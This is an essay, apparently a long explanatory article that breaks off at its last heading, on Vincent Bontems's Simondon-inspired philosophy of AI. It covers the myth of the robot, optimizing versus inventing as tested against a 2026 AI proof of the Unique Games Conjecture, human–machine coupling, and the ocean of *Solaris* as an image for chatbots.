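# Vincent Bontems on humans, machines and artificial intelligence

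## Who Bontems is and what he takes from Simondon

Vincent Bontems is a French philosopher of technology who argues that people misjudge artificial intelligence (AI) when they picture it as an obedient slave or a hostile rival, since neither picture fits how the machines work. He builds on Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), who held that people feel estranged from machines mainly because they do not understand them. Bontems wants people to understand how an AI system works before they decide what it is for. He worries most that systems whose decisions no one can explain may come to run society for the benefit of those who own capital, and that citizens may have no democratic means of changing the settings.

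### Career and writings

Bontems is a research director at the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission, and a professor at Paris-Saclay University. According to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Vincent Bontems*, his academic work is mainly on Simondon and Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962), a philosopher of science who thought that relations come before the things they relate. His applied work is closer to industry and includes the ancestry of technologies, the management of knowledge and the use of science fiction in design. He is also working on SPREADS, a project funded by France's Defence Innovation Agency on how risks from algorithms and data in science might evolve.

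He has done much to revive interest in Simondon. With Giovanni Carrozzini he founded a research group, the Atelier Simondon, at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. In 2013 he and Jean-Hugues Barthélémy organised a ten-day conference, and he edited its proceedings, *Gilbert Simondon ou l'invention du futur* (Bontems, 2016). In *Por que Simondon?*, a short intellectual biography in Portuguese translation, Bontems (2017) admits that this involvement biases his answer to why Simondon matters.

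Bontems has written only a little about AI, all of it recent. The fullest text, Bontems (2025), *A Inteligência Artificial à Luz das Ficções Científicas* ("AI in the light of scientific fictions", a Portuguese translation), is an article that followed a 2024 conference in Lisbon for Simondon's centenary. It deals with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content from patterns learned from data. According to a footnote, a generative AI system helped to translate the passages from Simondon. The article refers to three pages of an earlier book on the management of research, Bontems (2023), *Au nom de l'innovation*. Another book, Bontems (2025), *Fictions scientifiques*, published in October 2025, is a collection of thought experiments that rework Jorge Luis Borges's *Fictions* of 1944 in the light of AI. It is the first in a series named after Multiversalism, the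 movement Bontems co-founded to imagine other futures by joining science and fiction.

Simondon came from Saint-Étienne, an industrial town, and studied physics, electronics and mineralogy alongside philosophy. As a schoolteacher in Tours, he set up a technology workshop where his pupils built a television set. In 1958 he defended two theses, one on how individuals of every kind come into being and the other on machines. The thesis on machines became a classic of technical education, and Bontems thinks this success marginalized Simondon within philosophy, where colleagues dismissed him as a specialist.

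### Sorting machines by how they work

Bontems (2009), in *Gilbert Simondon's Genetic “Mecanology” and the understanding of laws of technical evolution*, uses engines to explain Simondon's basic rule. ("Mecanology" is an older French name for a science of machines.) Steam, electric, gas and spring engines are all called engines because they produce movement, but they have little in common inside. A spring engine releases energy stored by straining an elastic part, as a crossbow does, so it is closer to the crossbow than to the steam engine. Producing movement is the engine's *function*, what it does for its user. Its *functioning* is the set of internal operations that produce the movement. A *technical object*, in Simondon's sense, is a made thing considered by how it works and how it evolved. A *technical lineage* is a line of such objects descended from one operating principle.

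This rule conflicts with some common ways of talking about AI. Bontems objects that the definition of artificial intelligence that goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy specifies a function, the simulation of human abilities, but not how a system operates. Two systems could both meet that definition and still differ as much as a steam engine and a crossbow.

A lineage begins with what Simondon calls an abstract object. Each part is meant to do its own job without interfering with the others, and any unplanned exchange of energy between parts counts as a defect. Engineers improve the parts one at a time until a gain in one respect causes a loss in another. After that, the lineage advances only if someone rearranges the whole so that parts that used to obstruct one another now help. Simondon calls this evolution towards parts that support one another's functions *concretization*.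 Bontems reports that Simondon's favourite example is the air-cooled engine, where the fins on the cylinder both spread heat into the air and stiffen the cylinder. Simondon found the same pattern in electronic tubes from 1924 to 1952. The ebonite base shrank until it vanished, while the working parts grew to fill the glass bulb.

Concretization also involves an object's surroundings. The French engineer Jean Guimbal designed a turbine whose generator sits inside the water pipe, in a sealed housing full of oil. A generator small enough to fit there would normally melt, because its tightly packed wiring gives off so much heat. Guimbal's generator stirs the oil as it turns, the oil carries the heat to the wall of the housing, and the water that drives the turbine cools that wall from the other side. A stronger flow of water produces more heat but also removes more. Guimbal had to treat the cooling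 as solved before he could design the small generator that made it possible. Water and oil form the turbine's *associated milieu*, the surroundings that an object or a living being needs, and partly shapes, in order to work. Bontems adds that if "artificial" describes whatever survives only in a specially prepared environment, then a hothouse flower is artificial, and a machine that carries its own milieu with it has become more natural.

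Simondon applies these ideas at three levels. An *element* is a component, such as a transistor, that can serve in many different objects. A *technical individual* is a machine that works as a unit with its own associated milieu. It is made of elements and can join larger ensembles. A *technical ensemble* is a set of machines working together, such as a factory, a laboratory or a network, and Bontems extends the term back to the forge and the Neolithic site. People who treat a chatbot as somebody assume that it is an individual, which Bontems does not accept as a given.

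### Individuation

In Simondon's other thesis, the word "individual" covers crystals, plants and people. Simondon starts from *individuation*, the process by which an individual comes into being together with its milieu, whereas philosophers have tended to start from the finished individual and look for what made it. The simplest illustration, in Bontems's summary, is a crystal. When someone drops a seed into a supersaturated solution, a structure spreads outward from the seed, drawing on energy the solution already held. Fritz (2021), in *Alienation Beyond the Human*, takes a richer example, a plant, from the commentator Muriel Combes. The plant links sunlight to the minerals in the ground, and the earth around it becomes a milieu only through that activity.

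The *pre-individual* is the unresolved potential from which individuals form. Living beings keep some of this potential, so a plant or a person can keep changing after a crystal would have stopped. The *transindividual* is what people share and produce through one another, such as language and knowledge. It is more than interaction between already formed persons, because a culture exists before any of its members and each becomes a subject through it.

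Bontems draws on these ideas when he discusses AI. He keeps Simondon's distinction between optimizing and inventing, and argues that machines only optimize because nothing non-living has pre-individual potential, a point for which he cites his 2023 book. Barthélémy (2015), in *Life and Technology*, likewise reads Simondon as holding that the living being is a model which technical objects approach but never reach. The premise about pre-individual potential is speculative, though. Fritz, who is sympathetic, concedes that Simondon could not prove that a pre-individual state ever existed, and that he thought it plausible because of how matter behaves at the quantum level. A reader who rejects the premise can still accept everything about engines and turbines, but not the argument that only living beings invent.

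### Alienation and technical culture

For Simondon, *alienation* means that people are estranged from machines they use or serve without understanding them. In *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos*, a Spanish translation of the introduction to his thesis on machines, Simondon (2018) calls this ignorance the greatest cause of alienation in the contemporary world and says the machine itself is not to blame. He finds poor understanding even among people whose work involves machines. A worker tied to one machine repeats the same gestures until, out of habit, he no longer notices how it works. Owners and managers judge the machine by its price and results, while the scientist sees it as the application of a theoretical law. Simondon has more hope for the engineer who organises many machines and lives among them.

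Karl Marx traced alienation to ownership. In Fritz's summary of Marx, workers who own nothing but their capacity to work must sell it to whoever owns the factory, and both the work and its product then become foreign to them. Simondon agreed that this happens but denied that it is the whole cause. He argued that collective ownership would reduce alienation only if it led people to understand the machines. A works council that took over a plant but kept running it by the old routine would therefore do little to reduce alienation.

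Simondon (2017), in *On the mode of existence of technical objects*, the English edition of his thesis, also traces alienation further back than capitalism, to work as such, and treats the economic alienation that Marx described as one form of something wider. He thought that work connects people only as separate individuals with tasks to perform, and that invention connects them differently. Someone who only uses a technical object gets no more from it than from a book used as a wedge, whereas someone who understands it recovers the thought by which another person solved a problem. The machine then mediates a transindividual relation between them. Bontems puts the point more combatively. The title of his 2012 essay on Marx and Simondon translates as "Slaves and machines, same struggle!" On his reading, people first enslaved the machines, and their own alienation follows from that.

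Readers closer to Marx have objected to this. Bruschi (2016), in *Travail, technique et aliénation entre Simondon et Marx*, finds an account of the transindividual already in Marx, and objects that Simondon separates the transindividual from the alienation that arises in production and so misses the conflict there. *Overcoming Simondonian Alienation* (2022) credits Simondon's analysis of how machines work inside but finds that he underrates the political and economic forces that help determine which machines get built. The objection seems right, and AI makes it more pressing, because a company that owns a system can keep its workings secret and so decide who can learn how it works. The objection applies less to Bontems than to Simondon, because control by the owners of capital is central to Bontems's fears about AI.

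Simondon's remedy is *technical culture*, a culture in which people understand how machines work and what human effort they embody. He wanted ordinary schooling to teach this, and wrote that a child should know what self-regulation or positive feedback is, just as the child knows mathematical theorems. The workshop in Tours was a small attempt at such teaching. His reasons were also political, since rulers now govern people and machines together but use ideas that date from a world of crafts and farming, and much of what they need to know never reaches them in a form they can use. Bontems (2018), in *On the current uses of Simondon's philosophy of technology*, describes the aim as the "mutual emancipation of man and machine". This is harder to define for machines than for people, but on the most modest reading, a machine is free when its owners stop judging it by its usefulness alone and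 let it develop according to its own way of working.

### Progress and innovation

If functioning is the measure, a machine improves when its parts and its surroundings work together better, whether or not anyone wants to buy it. Bontems notes that some objects that look obsolete have only gone out of fashion, and that others sold as new hide an archaic mechanism. Industry has moved technical progress away from the products in shops, which follow fashion, to the standard components inside them and the networks that connect them.

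In the same paper Bontems asks whether progress of this kind has a calculable rhythm. Simondon had described long stretches of gradual improvement that end in saturation and then in a sudden reorganisation. Bontems proposes to describe the timing with a log-periodic law, a type of equation that researchers have applied to earthquake aftershocks, stock market crashes and the history of jazz. The law is d(n) = d(0)/gⁿ, where d(n) is the time between the nth crisis in a lineage and the date at which the lineage's evolution ends, and g is a constant for that lineage. If g is 2, each crisis falls half as far from the end as the one before, so the crises come closer and closer together. The law gives only the probable dates of upheavals, not their content. Bontems grants that many theoretical problems remain. An obvious one is that an analyst who can choose both the constants and the events that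 count as crises will find a fit rather easily.

Even a successful forecast would concern inventions, which reorganise how an object works. Bontems reserves the word *innovation* for changes meant to increase an object's value, and either can occur without the other. In a 1968 interview, Simondon maintained that a heat engine is in some respects superior to an electric one because it runs without a network, and he recalled how useful steam engines had been to the French Resistance at the end of the war. "What a strange point of view!" Bontems comments, before admitting to a dilemma, since Simondon offers a law of pure technique and most people want to know about something less pure. The distinction is still useful for judging AI, because strong sales of a product are not evidence, by this standard, that the technology has advanced.

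Fourteen years later, Bontems devoted a book, *Au nom de l'innovation*, to the distinction. He argues that innovation has eclipsed the idea of progress and that the word "innovation" blurs the search for progress with the search for profit and power. He proposes to reserve the label "technologies of the future" for innovations that offer futures less short-lived than the present one.

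## Why the machine is neither slave nor rival

### Simondon's argument about the robot

Bontems takes his case against the slave and the rival from the introduction to Simondon's 1958 thesis on machines. OpenEdition Books reprints part of the passage as an *Épigraphe*. Simondon leaves some steps unstated, but the argument is roughly this:

1. People treat machines as assemblages of matter that have a use but no meaning of their own.
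2. The same people also suppose that machines are robots, which bear them ill will or may at any moment attack or revolt.
3. They want to go on treating machines as useful matter and also to prevent the revolt, so they speak of putting machines at the service of man and expect enslavement to rule out rebellion.
4. Only a being with a will of its own could rebel or need enslaving. The slave and the rival are therefore the same figure, the robot, an imagined double of man.
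5. The robot does not exist. It is no more a machine than a statue is a living being.
6. The wish for a robot comes from people who want to dominate other people. They hope to stand behind a thinking machine, safe from danger and from any feeling of weakness, and to triumph through it.
7. Neither mastery nor rivalry, then, describes a relation that anyone has with a real machine.

Simondon's conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that only a being with a will could rebel or need enslaving. He does say that it is contradictory to regard machines as both dead matter and enemies. He adds that an educated person would never attribute good or bad intentions to the figures in a painting, yet talks about threatening machines as if they had souls. Some twenty years later, Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis, was still objecting to phrases such as "conscious machine" and "artificial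 brain", according to a 2025 essay in La Vie des idées that applies Simondon's criticism to today's AI.

Bontems quotes the remark about domination at length and describes the thinking machine as a myth born of the will to power. The remark is a weak argument, because people can want a thing for bad reasons and still build it. The conclusion depends on the claim that the robot does not exist. Simondon gave better grounds for that claim in other texts, which Alombert has collected in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*.

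In 1953 he distinguished the robot from the automaton. A robot exists to imitate man and needs a spectator who believes the illusion. His ancient examples were the wooden figures whose legs Daedalus separated so that they seemed ready to run away, and the statue of Memnon, which gave out sounds when the dawn sun struck it. An automaton exists to carry out a task without anyone directing it, and it need not resemble a person. The calculating machine at the Institut Blaise Pascal worked in binary numbers, which people can use only with great strain. A machine that worked in decimals, as people do, would have needed far more parts. Person and machine reach the same result by different methods, each suited to its user's structure.

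Simondon treated robots and automata as separate things. A chatbot is both, because its makers built it to carry out tasks and trained it to converse like a person. The illusion of talking to a person is now part of the product, and proving that the robot is a myth will not dispel it.

Simondon's other argument, in a supplementary note to his thesis on individuation, is that a technical being is more than a tool because it has some autonomy, but less than a slave because a slave can revolt. For that reason, he thought that even the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave. A machine can go wrong and behave like a living being gone mad, but revolt requires a change of purpose, and a machine has only the purpose its makers gave it. The better the machine, the more closely it regulates itself by that purpose. This rules out the resentful robot of fiction, but a machine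 that keeps ever more closely to a badly chosen purpose can still do great damage without revolting.

### Calculating and writing

Bontems applies the argument to generative AI, arguing that a language model calculates rather than writes. The model works on *tokens*, short strings of characters. Training adjusts its internal settings until they reflect how likely tokens are to occur together in an enormous body of text. When a user types a question, the model converts it into long lists of numbers, or vectors, and uses them to compute how probable each next token is. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Bontems also mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. He describes this as a stage that filters the result, though many systems answer without it.

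Bontems argues that a text in the strict sense has a sender, a receiver and a situation in which the sender addresses the receiver. The machine only simulates these, though a person can still read its output as meaningful. For the first time in history, people can read documents that look like texts but that nobody wrote, in the sense that they are not the trace of anyone's thinking.

The contrast between calculating and writing does not settle much by itself, since a neuroscientist could also describe a novelist's brain as electrochemical signals, without mentioning writing. Bontems is more persuasive about the comparison between model and brain. No one can follow all the operations inside a large model, and no one understands in any detail how a brain produces a sentence. Explaining the model by its likeness to the brain therefore explains the obscure by the more obscure (*obscurum per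 obscurius*), and he thinks that people who do so are projecting themselves onto the machine. This is as good a reason not to deny the likeness with much confidence as it is not to assert it. Bontems hedges his denial accordingly, writing that, as far as anyone can determine, a language model does not work like a brain engaged in writing.

Bontems borrows the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's comparison between asking whether a computer can think and asking whether a submarine can swim. Dijkstra's wording was slightly different. In his keynote address *The threats to computing science*, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Dijkstra on thinking machines* (2005), he called the question about computers "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He was dismissing the question, whereas Bontems uses the comparison to argue that computers cannot think. The difference matters because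 a submarine crosses the ocean whether or not people call that swimming.

Bontems also extends the comparison to models that write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. He likens this to a submarine that surfaces from time to time, so that an observer can compare its course with the one a swimmer might have taken. The observer still has no evidence that the submarine swims, but can start to work out how it got where it did.

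Simondon had found the same idea in Pierre de Latil's 1953 introduction to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Latil denied that an electronic calculator thinks. He wrote that it uses an entirely different process to carry out an activity that plays the same role in the machine as thought does in people, and that it can spare people the need to think as a car spares them the need to walk. The American edition was nevertheless titled *Thinking by Machine*, with a preface by Isaac Asimov, known for his robot stories. Simondon adopted Latil's conclusion. In another text of 1953, he described humans and machines as performing equivalent functions through different operations.

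### Whether it matters how a machine works

Latil's car also suggests an objection, which is that a machine can take over people's work or endanger them without thinking as they do. Cars do not walk, but they have replaced a great deal of walking, and they kill pedestrians.

Mathematicians experienced some of this in 2026, and hearing that the AI system only calculated would not have helped them. On 11 September friends began to warn Dor Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the AI company OpenAI was rumoured to have a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem on which he is a leading expert. If he had results of his own, this was the time to share them. Three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result before the AI proof came out, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

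Bontems still classifies machines by their functioning, and he holds that an analogy between a machine and a living being has to rest on how each of them works. But he concedes that functional equivalence can be a sound basis for analysis when one studies how society as a whole operates. At that level, it justifies trying to anticipate what will happen as machines take over operations that people used to perform. He connects this with Simondon's early plan to compare systems as black boxes, by the part each plays in something larger, without knowing what is inside it.

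That concession covers most of what people want to know about AI. Employment, false information, control over public decisions and Bontems's own political fears all depend on what systems do within a society. The concession also exposes an ambiguity in the word "rival", which can mean an enemy with intentions or a competitor that only has to do the same job. Simondon's argument counts against the idea that machines are enemies, but it doesn't address whether they are competitors.

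Knowing how a machine works is still useful, because things that share a function can fail in different ways. A tired clerk and a language model may both mishandle an insurance claim, but the clerk is less likely to cite a policy that does not exist, and their errors need different remedies. The distinction between function and functioning is best taken as a guide to where machines will go wrong and how to correct them, but it does not show that they cannot replace people.

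### The automaton that learns

Simondon later gave machines more credit. According to Bontems, he distinguished three stages of automaton in a 1980 course on art and nature. Clocks and the mechanical figures of the eighteenth-century inventor Jacques de Vaucanson simply run through their movements. Self-regulating automata measure the gap between their target and their behaviour and reduce it through feedback. Simondon's examples were the mechanism that the mathematician Norbert Wiener designed for anti-aircraft defence and the homeostat, a self-stabilizing device built by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. The most advanced automata can also investigate and learn, which lets them discover optimized solutions to the problems that people set them. His example was a teaching computer that adapts its pace and type of question to the student.

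In the supplementary note, Simondon allowed that machines adapt, but only by what he called training (*dressage*), which makes behaviour more stereotyped and ties it more closely to one environment. He reserved learning, which makes a being readier for different environments, for living individuals. He also wrote that a machine has questions to answer but no problems, since a real problem puts the solver's own structure in doubt. By 1980, at least in the Portuguese wording of Bontems's article, he attributed both learning and problems to automata.

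Bontems concludes that the course qualifies Simondon's 1958 critique of the robot, which had assumed that automatism and autonomy exclude each other. By then, Simondon had shifted his attack from the myth of the robot to the idea of progress through endless growth. He had also begun to compare an integrated circuit, with its thousands of transistors on a few square millimetres of silicon, to a colony instead of an individual. Bontems uses a similar image when he compares generative AI to the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*.

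Neural networks make the older view even harder to defend. Simondon held that an automaton does not incorporate the information it receives into its structure, and that this structure determines in advance what kind of information it can acquire. But training a neural network means changing its internal connections in response to data. Its makers therefore know less about what it will do than clockmakers know about what a clock will do, though this does not make the machine hostile.

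### Optimizing, inventing and the Unique Games Conjecture

Bontems does not think the 1980 course removes the distinction between optimizing and inventing, which he still bases on the pre-individual potential that machines lack. He says little more to defend the distinction, but Cécile Malaspina, the principal English translator of Simondon's thesis on machines, has argued for it more fully.

*Invention and Metamorphosis* (Malaspina, 2024) draws on lectures of 1965–66 in which Simondon compared invention to the change from larva to butterfly. Mental images begin as loose anticipations. Experience fits them to the world, and they gradually form a tightly linked system. Invention happens when that system loosens and the images play freely again, then regroup around a new principle. Simondon saw the same pattern in infants. A baby who has settled into a routine of waking at night starts to wake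 at any hour, then settles into a new routine with fewer meals.

Malaspina argues that machine learning has nothing comparable, because designers fix in advance what a system models and what counts as success. She therefore prefers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "automated optimization", a term she takes from the engineer and philosopher Yagmur Denizhan. She grants that machines outdo people at predictable operations within a fixed model, but doubts that an algorithm built to solve given problems could drop its own organising principle or start finding new problems.

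OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a hard test for this view. In a unique game, a player assigns one of *k* values to each variable. Each constraint links two variables, and for any value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that for all small positive ε and δ, there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than δ of them. Roughly, a task is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. It follows that for a wide range of optimization problems, approximating the best solution even slightly better than the standard technique does is also NP-hard.

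OpenAI released the Unique Games proof on 6 October 2026 along with hundreds of other results. The company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an internal model produced them, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The next day Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, published text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a candidate solution, so that a few random checks can expose a bad one. Moshkovitz said this one was neither the "long code" nor the "short code",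 both familiar to specialists, and that it relied on a strange recursive construction.

Judged by its result, this is an invention. A new kind of code that settles a long-open conjecture is at least a close parallel to the reorganisations that mark invention in a technical lineage. It is certainly not one of the predictable operations at which Malaspina thought machines excel. In May of the same year, an OpenAI model had already disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called that result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, though human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

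A fixed goal cannot be what separates optimizing from inventing. The model was optimizing, since it searched for something that would meet a fixed standard. But a human mathematician who proved the conjecture would have aimed at the same statement under the same rules of proof, and nobody would have refused to call her new code an invention.

Bontems published his article almost a year before the proof, but he could make a better reply, that invention is a process rather than a result. On this view, an inventor is a living being whose way of thinking breaks down and re-forms. A trained model normally keeps the same internal settings while it works, so it may produce a new construction without going through such a change. The reply fits the rest of his philosophy, since he refuses to class machines with living beings because of what they produce.

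This reply has serious drawbacks, though. If invention is a process that only living beings can undergo, no output could count against the claim that machines do not invent, and the claim does not help us predict what machines will produce next. Anyone who took it to mean that new ideas in mathematics would have to come from people was wrong. The reply also fits poorly with Simondon's own practice. He and Bontems recognise inventions by looking at objects, and neither had to examine Jean Guimbal's state of mind to see that his turbine was an invention. Bontems's warning against explaining the obscure by the more obscure also applies here, because an argument from process needs a better account than anyone has of what happens in a mathematician's head and in a model. Without one, Bontems has to fall back on pre-individual potential.

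The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that people pose the problems and machines solve them. Khot posed this one. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so someone chose the question and the machine did most of the rest. Even this division is not clean, because to find its code, the model must in some sense have asked whether a code with the right properties could exist, and it seems no one had asked this in quite the same form. But the claim is at least testable against future results, and it is close to what Moshkovitz expects. She can imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people who have vision and creative ideas and use AI to check and carry them out.

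## Living and working with AI: coupling and technical culture

### Among open machines

If people pose problems and machines solve them, the two still have to work together. Simondon's model for this was an orchestra, with the machines as musicians and a person as the conductor.

Simondon arrived at the model through a complaint about automation. People who idolise machines, he wrote in 1958, rate a machine by how automatic it is. He thought automatism a rather low grade of technical perfection, because an engineer who makes a machine fully automatic gives up many things it could have done. A better machine, which Simondon called an open machine, keeps a *margin of indeterminacy*, meaning that its construction leaves part of its behaviour to be settled by outside information. Crevoisier and Widmaier (2023), in *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)*, reprint the passage with another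 from the same book, where he says that people who merely carry tools compete with machines. He thought people's proper role was to invent machines and solve problems of compatibility between them. A human "living interpreter" has to make one machine's output usable by the next. Lamarre (2012), in *Humans and Machines*, stresses that this interpreter works between the machines and not above them.

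One of Simondon's examples was the calculating machine, which does more than add automatically. Its circuits can be switched in a great many ways, so it can also extract cube roots or translate a simple text. A programmer temporarily narrows this margin of indeterminacy, and another programmer can narrow it differently. Reigeluth (2017), in *Aliénation, travail et culture technique chez Simondon*, concludes that the computer is powerful because it is only weakly automated, since it has no purpose without a program.

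The closest form of joint work is *coupling*. In his thesis on machines, Simondon describes a person and a machine as coupled when together they perform a self-regulating function better and more finely than either does alone. He explains this by comparing their memories. A machine keeps whatever it receives, in any quantity and without order, while a person forgets most of the detail but keeps its form and uses it to make sense of new material.

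Giving orders to a machine is not coupling. Simondon thought that someone who only starts a prearranged operation stays outside it, knowing what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. This fairly describes how most people use a chatbot. An editor who sees where a draft went wrong and changes the source material or the question accordingly comes closer to coupling. A clerk who only approves outputs is further from it, and will probably do the task badly. In a note that Alombert reprints, Simondon observes that machines make better automatons than people do because they are more precise and stable, while people always risk inventing something.

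### AlphaFold and the division of labour

Bontems calls his version of coupling a *hybrid cognitive system*. The human and the machine together produce knowledge that neither could produce alone, because the human cannot process so much information and the machine cannot judge what is relevant.

Bontems's main scientific example is AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The predictions are reliable enough for researchers to treat the molecules they later make as analogous to the predicted ones. But a real protein folds step by step in particular surroundings, and Bontems argues that AlphaFold gives only the result of this individuation, not the process. Two structures can match even though very different operations produced them. He adds that the prediction leaves out the protein's associated milieu. Some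 structures can exist only at a precise acidity, or in combination with a zinc atom. The laboratories whose experiments supplied the data had provided such conditions, and a laboratory that wants to make the molecule must provide them again. Bontems therefore reserves the phrase "technical individuation", which Simondon did not use, for the whole process that leads to a new molecule, including the people and equipment involved.

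The zinc example is good but dated. In 2021, DeepMind showed a case where AlphaFold 2 had correctly placed the parts of a protein that hold a zinc atom, although the program did not represent the zinc. The data already reflected the protein's milieu. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, does represent zinc and other ions and predicts where they sit, but a user still has to tell it that zinc is present and cannot specify the acidity. So the gap Bontems describes is real, but what the program leaves out changes from one version to the next.

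Bontems's claim that machines cannot judge relevance is weaker. It holds for AlphaFold, which cannot identify which protein matters to a doctor. But a system that looks up documents before it answers has to select the few relevant to the user's question, and that is a judgement of relevance to a goal. People still decide whether the goal is worth pursuing, more because someone has to be accountable for the choice than because machines cannot propose goals.

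### The interpreting machine

Generative AI fits Simondon's account less well than AlphaFold does, because it does some of the interpreting. Simondon partly anticipated this in a course of 1968–69, where he discussed "higher-order information machines". The best known of these was the reading machine, which he suggested engineers might one day generalise into an "interpreting machine". Its basic function might be autocorrelation, which compares a signal with a shifted copy of itself to reveal recurring patterns.

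Bontems traces the history of reading machines to show what such a change involves. In 1913 Edmund Fournier built a device for blind people that turned each printed letter into a changing chord. Listeners managed about one word a minute, and later prototypes at Haskins Laboratories in the United States raised this only to five. In the late 1960s Alvin Liberman, one of the designers, realised that the machine should instead identify groups of letters that a speaker pronounces together and voice them through a synthesizer. Ray Kurzweil brought the first practical reading machine to market in 1976. It did a good part of the interpreting, which Fournier's device had left entirely to the listener.

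Machinery once displaced the tool-carrying worker from the centre of production, and Bontems suspects that AI may now be doing the same to human thought in the handling of meaning. Humans would then lose the role of conductor among machines, which Simondon had reserved for a living being. This has already begun in software, where a language model can call other programs, read their results and select which to run next. Reigeluth, more cautious in 2017, thought machine learning was taking over part of the technician's presence among machines without replacing the technician.

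Simondon discussed a calculating machine in 1958 and an interpreting machine in his 1968–69 course. Bontems uses the later course to argue that Simondon's general theory of technology has room for generative AI. Some readers doubt that Simondon can help with questions about AI. Alioui (2025), in *Penser le « numérique » avec Gilbert Simondon*, sets out to explain why a philosopher so devoted to technology completely ignored computing, computers and software, though "completely" is too strong given his discussions of these two machines.

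A companion volume, Alioui (2025), *Le symbolisme technologique de Gilbert Simondon*, raises a deeper difficulty. Anyone who calculates needs signs that stay the same throughout, whether beads on an abacus, letters or the bits in a computer. But Simondon prized objects whose invention can continue, and in his early work he treated the finished sign as a degraded kind of symbol. He had no philosophy of language and little to offer on logic. The 1968–69 course does not resolve the difficulty. Bontems likens autocorrelation to how a model learns, by testing billions of times how probable a token is among other tokens. A closer parallel, which he does not draw, is *attention*, the central operation of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Attention compares the tokens of a text with one another, but it does so by standards acquired in training, which plain autocorrelation lacks.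 Both comparisons show only a resemblance, and Bontems himself grants that Simondon's foresight does not explain exactly how AI works or relieve the alienation of people who cannot find out.

### The ocean in *Solaris*

Since nobody can fully explain how these systems work, Bontems turns to a novel. In Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists on a space station study a vast ocean that appears to be alive. It sends them figures drawn from their most intimate memories, and the hero meets a double of his wife, who died years before.

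The comparison starts from the idea that no individual is behind the replies. The ocean produces the double, and the ocean is not a person either. A chatbot's answers likewise come from a technical network that works on another scale. Bontems applies this even to a model installed on a single computer and disconnected. The computer's casing does not mark the limits of an individual, because the model runs there rather than elsewhere only by accident.

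The double also has no personality of her own. Her character comes from the hero's memories, and in Bontems's retelling she can exist only while she interacts with him. A chatbot's personality likewise exists only within its exchanges with a user. The chatbot can simulate emotion because it processes what people have written to one another. The comparison is most useful in showing that the user's attachment is nonetheless real and does not end when the user knows that nobody is there. Simondon's robot needed a spectator who believed in the illusion, but a lonely user can know how a chatbot works and still depend on it.

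There is also a difference in scale. Lem's scientists gradually realise that the ocean is studying them. Bontems asks users to stop thinking of a chatbot as an assistant and to consider it from the side of the global network, which in his words conducts a large-scale experiment in manipulating individuals. This goes too far, because an experiment in manipulation needs someone who wants a result. Companies do measure how users respond and adjust their products, but then the companies are the experimenters. By giving that role to the network, Bontems comes close to bringing back the scheming machine that he and Simondon had dismissed as a myth.

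Bontems applies the term "hallucination" to the users of AI rather than to its output. In his view, users hallucinate whenever they take a string of tokens for the thoughts of an individual mind. He fears that without technical understanding they will come to treat the output as an oracle, much as some of Lem's scientists treat the ocean as a god. The warning is sound, but the usual complaint about AI hallucinations still holds, because a court ruling invented by a chatbot is false even if the reader has no illusions about what wrote it.

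### Why this fiction and not the robot

Bontems rejects the robot as a product of the imagination but then reasons from a living ocean. He admits that the move is bold, and defends it with a course on imagination and invention that Simondon gave in 1965–66. In that course, Simondon described science fiction as one of the forms in which images recover a prophetic function. A good image extends a tendency already at work in the world. Because it involves feeling as well as knowledge, it can also lead people to act, which a bare forecast seldom does. Vaccari, in *La teoría de la imagen de Gilbert Simondon*, points out that this notion of the image is missing from Simondon's two theses of 1958 and that reconciling it with them is a challenge.

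Simondon offers a way to tell the cases apart. Reigeluth quotes his remark that an image is not a stereotype. A stereotype sorts the world into categories that a community already has. By that test the robot is a stereotype, because people see in it the servant or enemy they already know, whereas people faced with Lem's ocean have to give up the assumption that intelligence must belong to an individual. Bontems adds the condition that where the complete technical scheme is unknown, a fiction must rest on an adequate paradigm.

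That condition is nearly circular. To judge whether *Solaris* is adequate, readers must already know a good deal about how AI works, and the novel was supposed to help because they do not. Partial knowledge offers a way out, as another of Bontems's examples shows. In 1964 Robert Escarpit, who directed an institute of literature in Bordeaux, published *Le Littératron*, a comic novel about a reading machine. He started from a colleague's article on using computers to identify authors by their word frequencies, and supposed that the procedure could be reversed to produce any text on demand. In the novel, the invention leads to false news, diplomatic trouble and populist speeches that bring incompetent politicians to power. Escarpit imagined a single machine, not a service that millions could use at once. Still, by Bontems's own standard, *Le Littératron* looks like the better guide, because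 Escarpit reasoned from a statistical principle not very far from that of a language model, whereas nobody in *Solaris* knows how the ocean works.

### How opaque are these systems?

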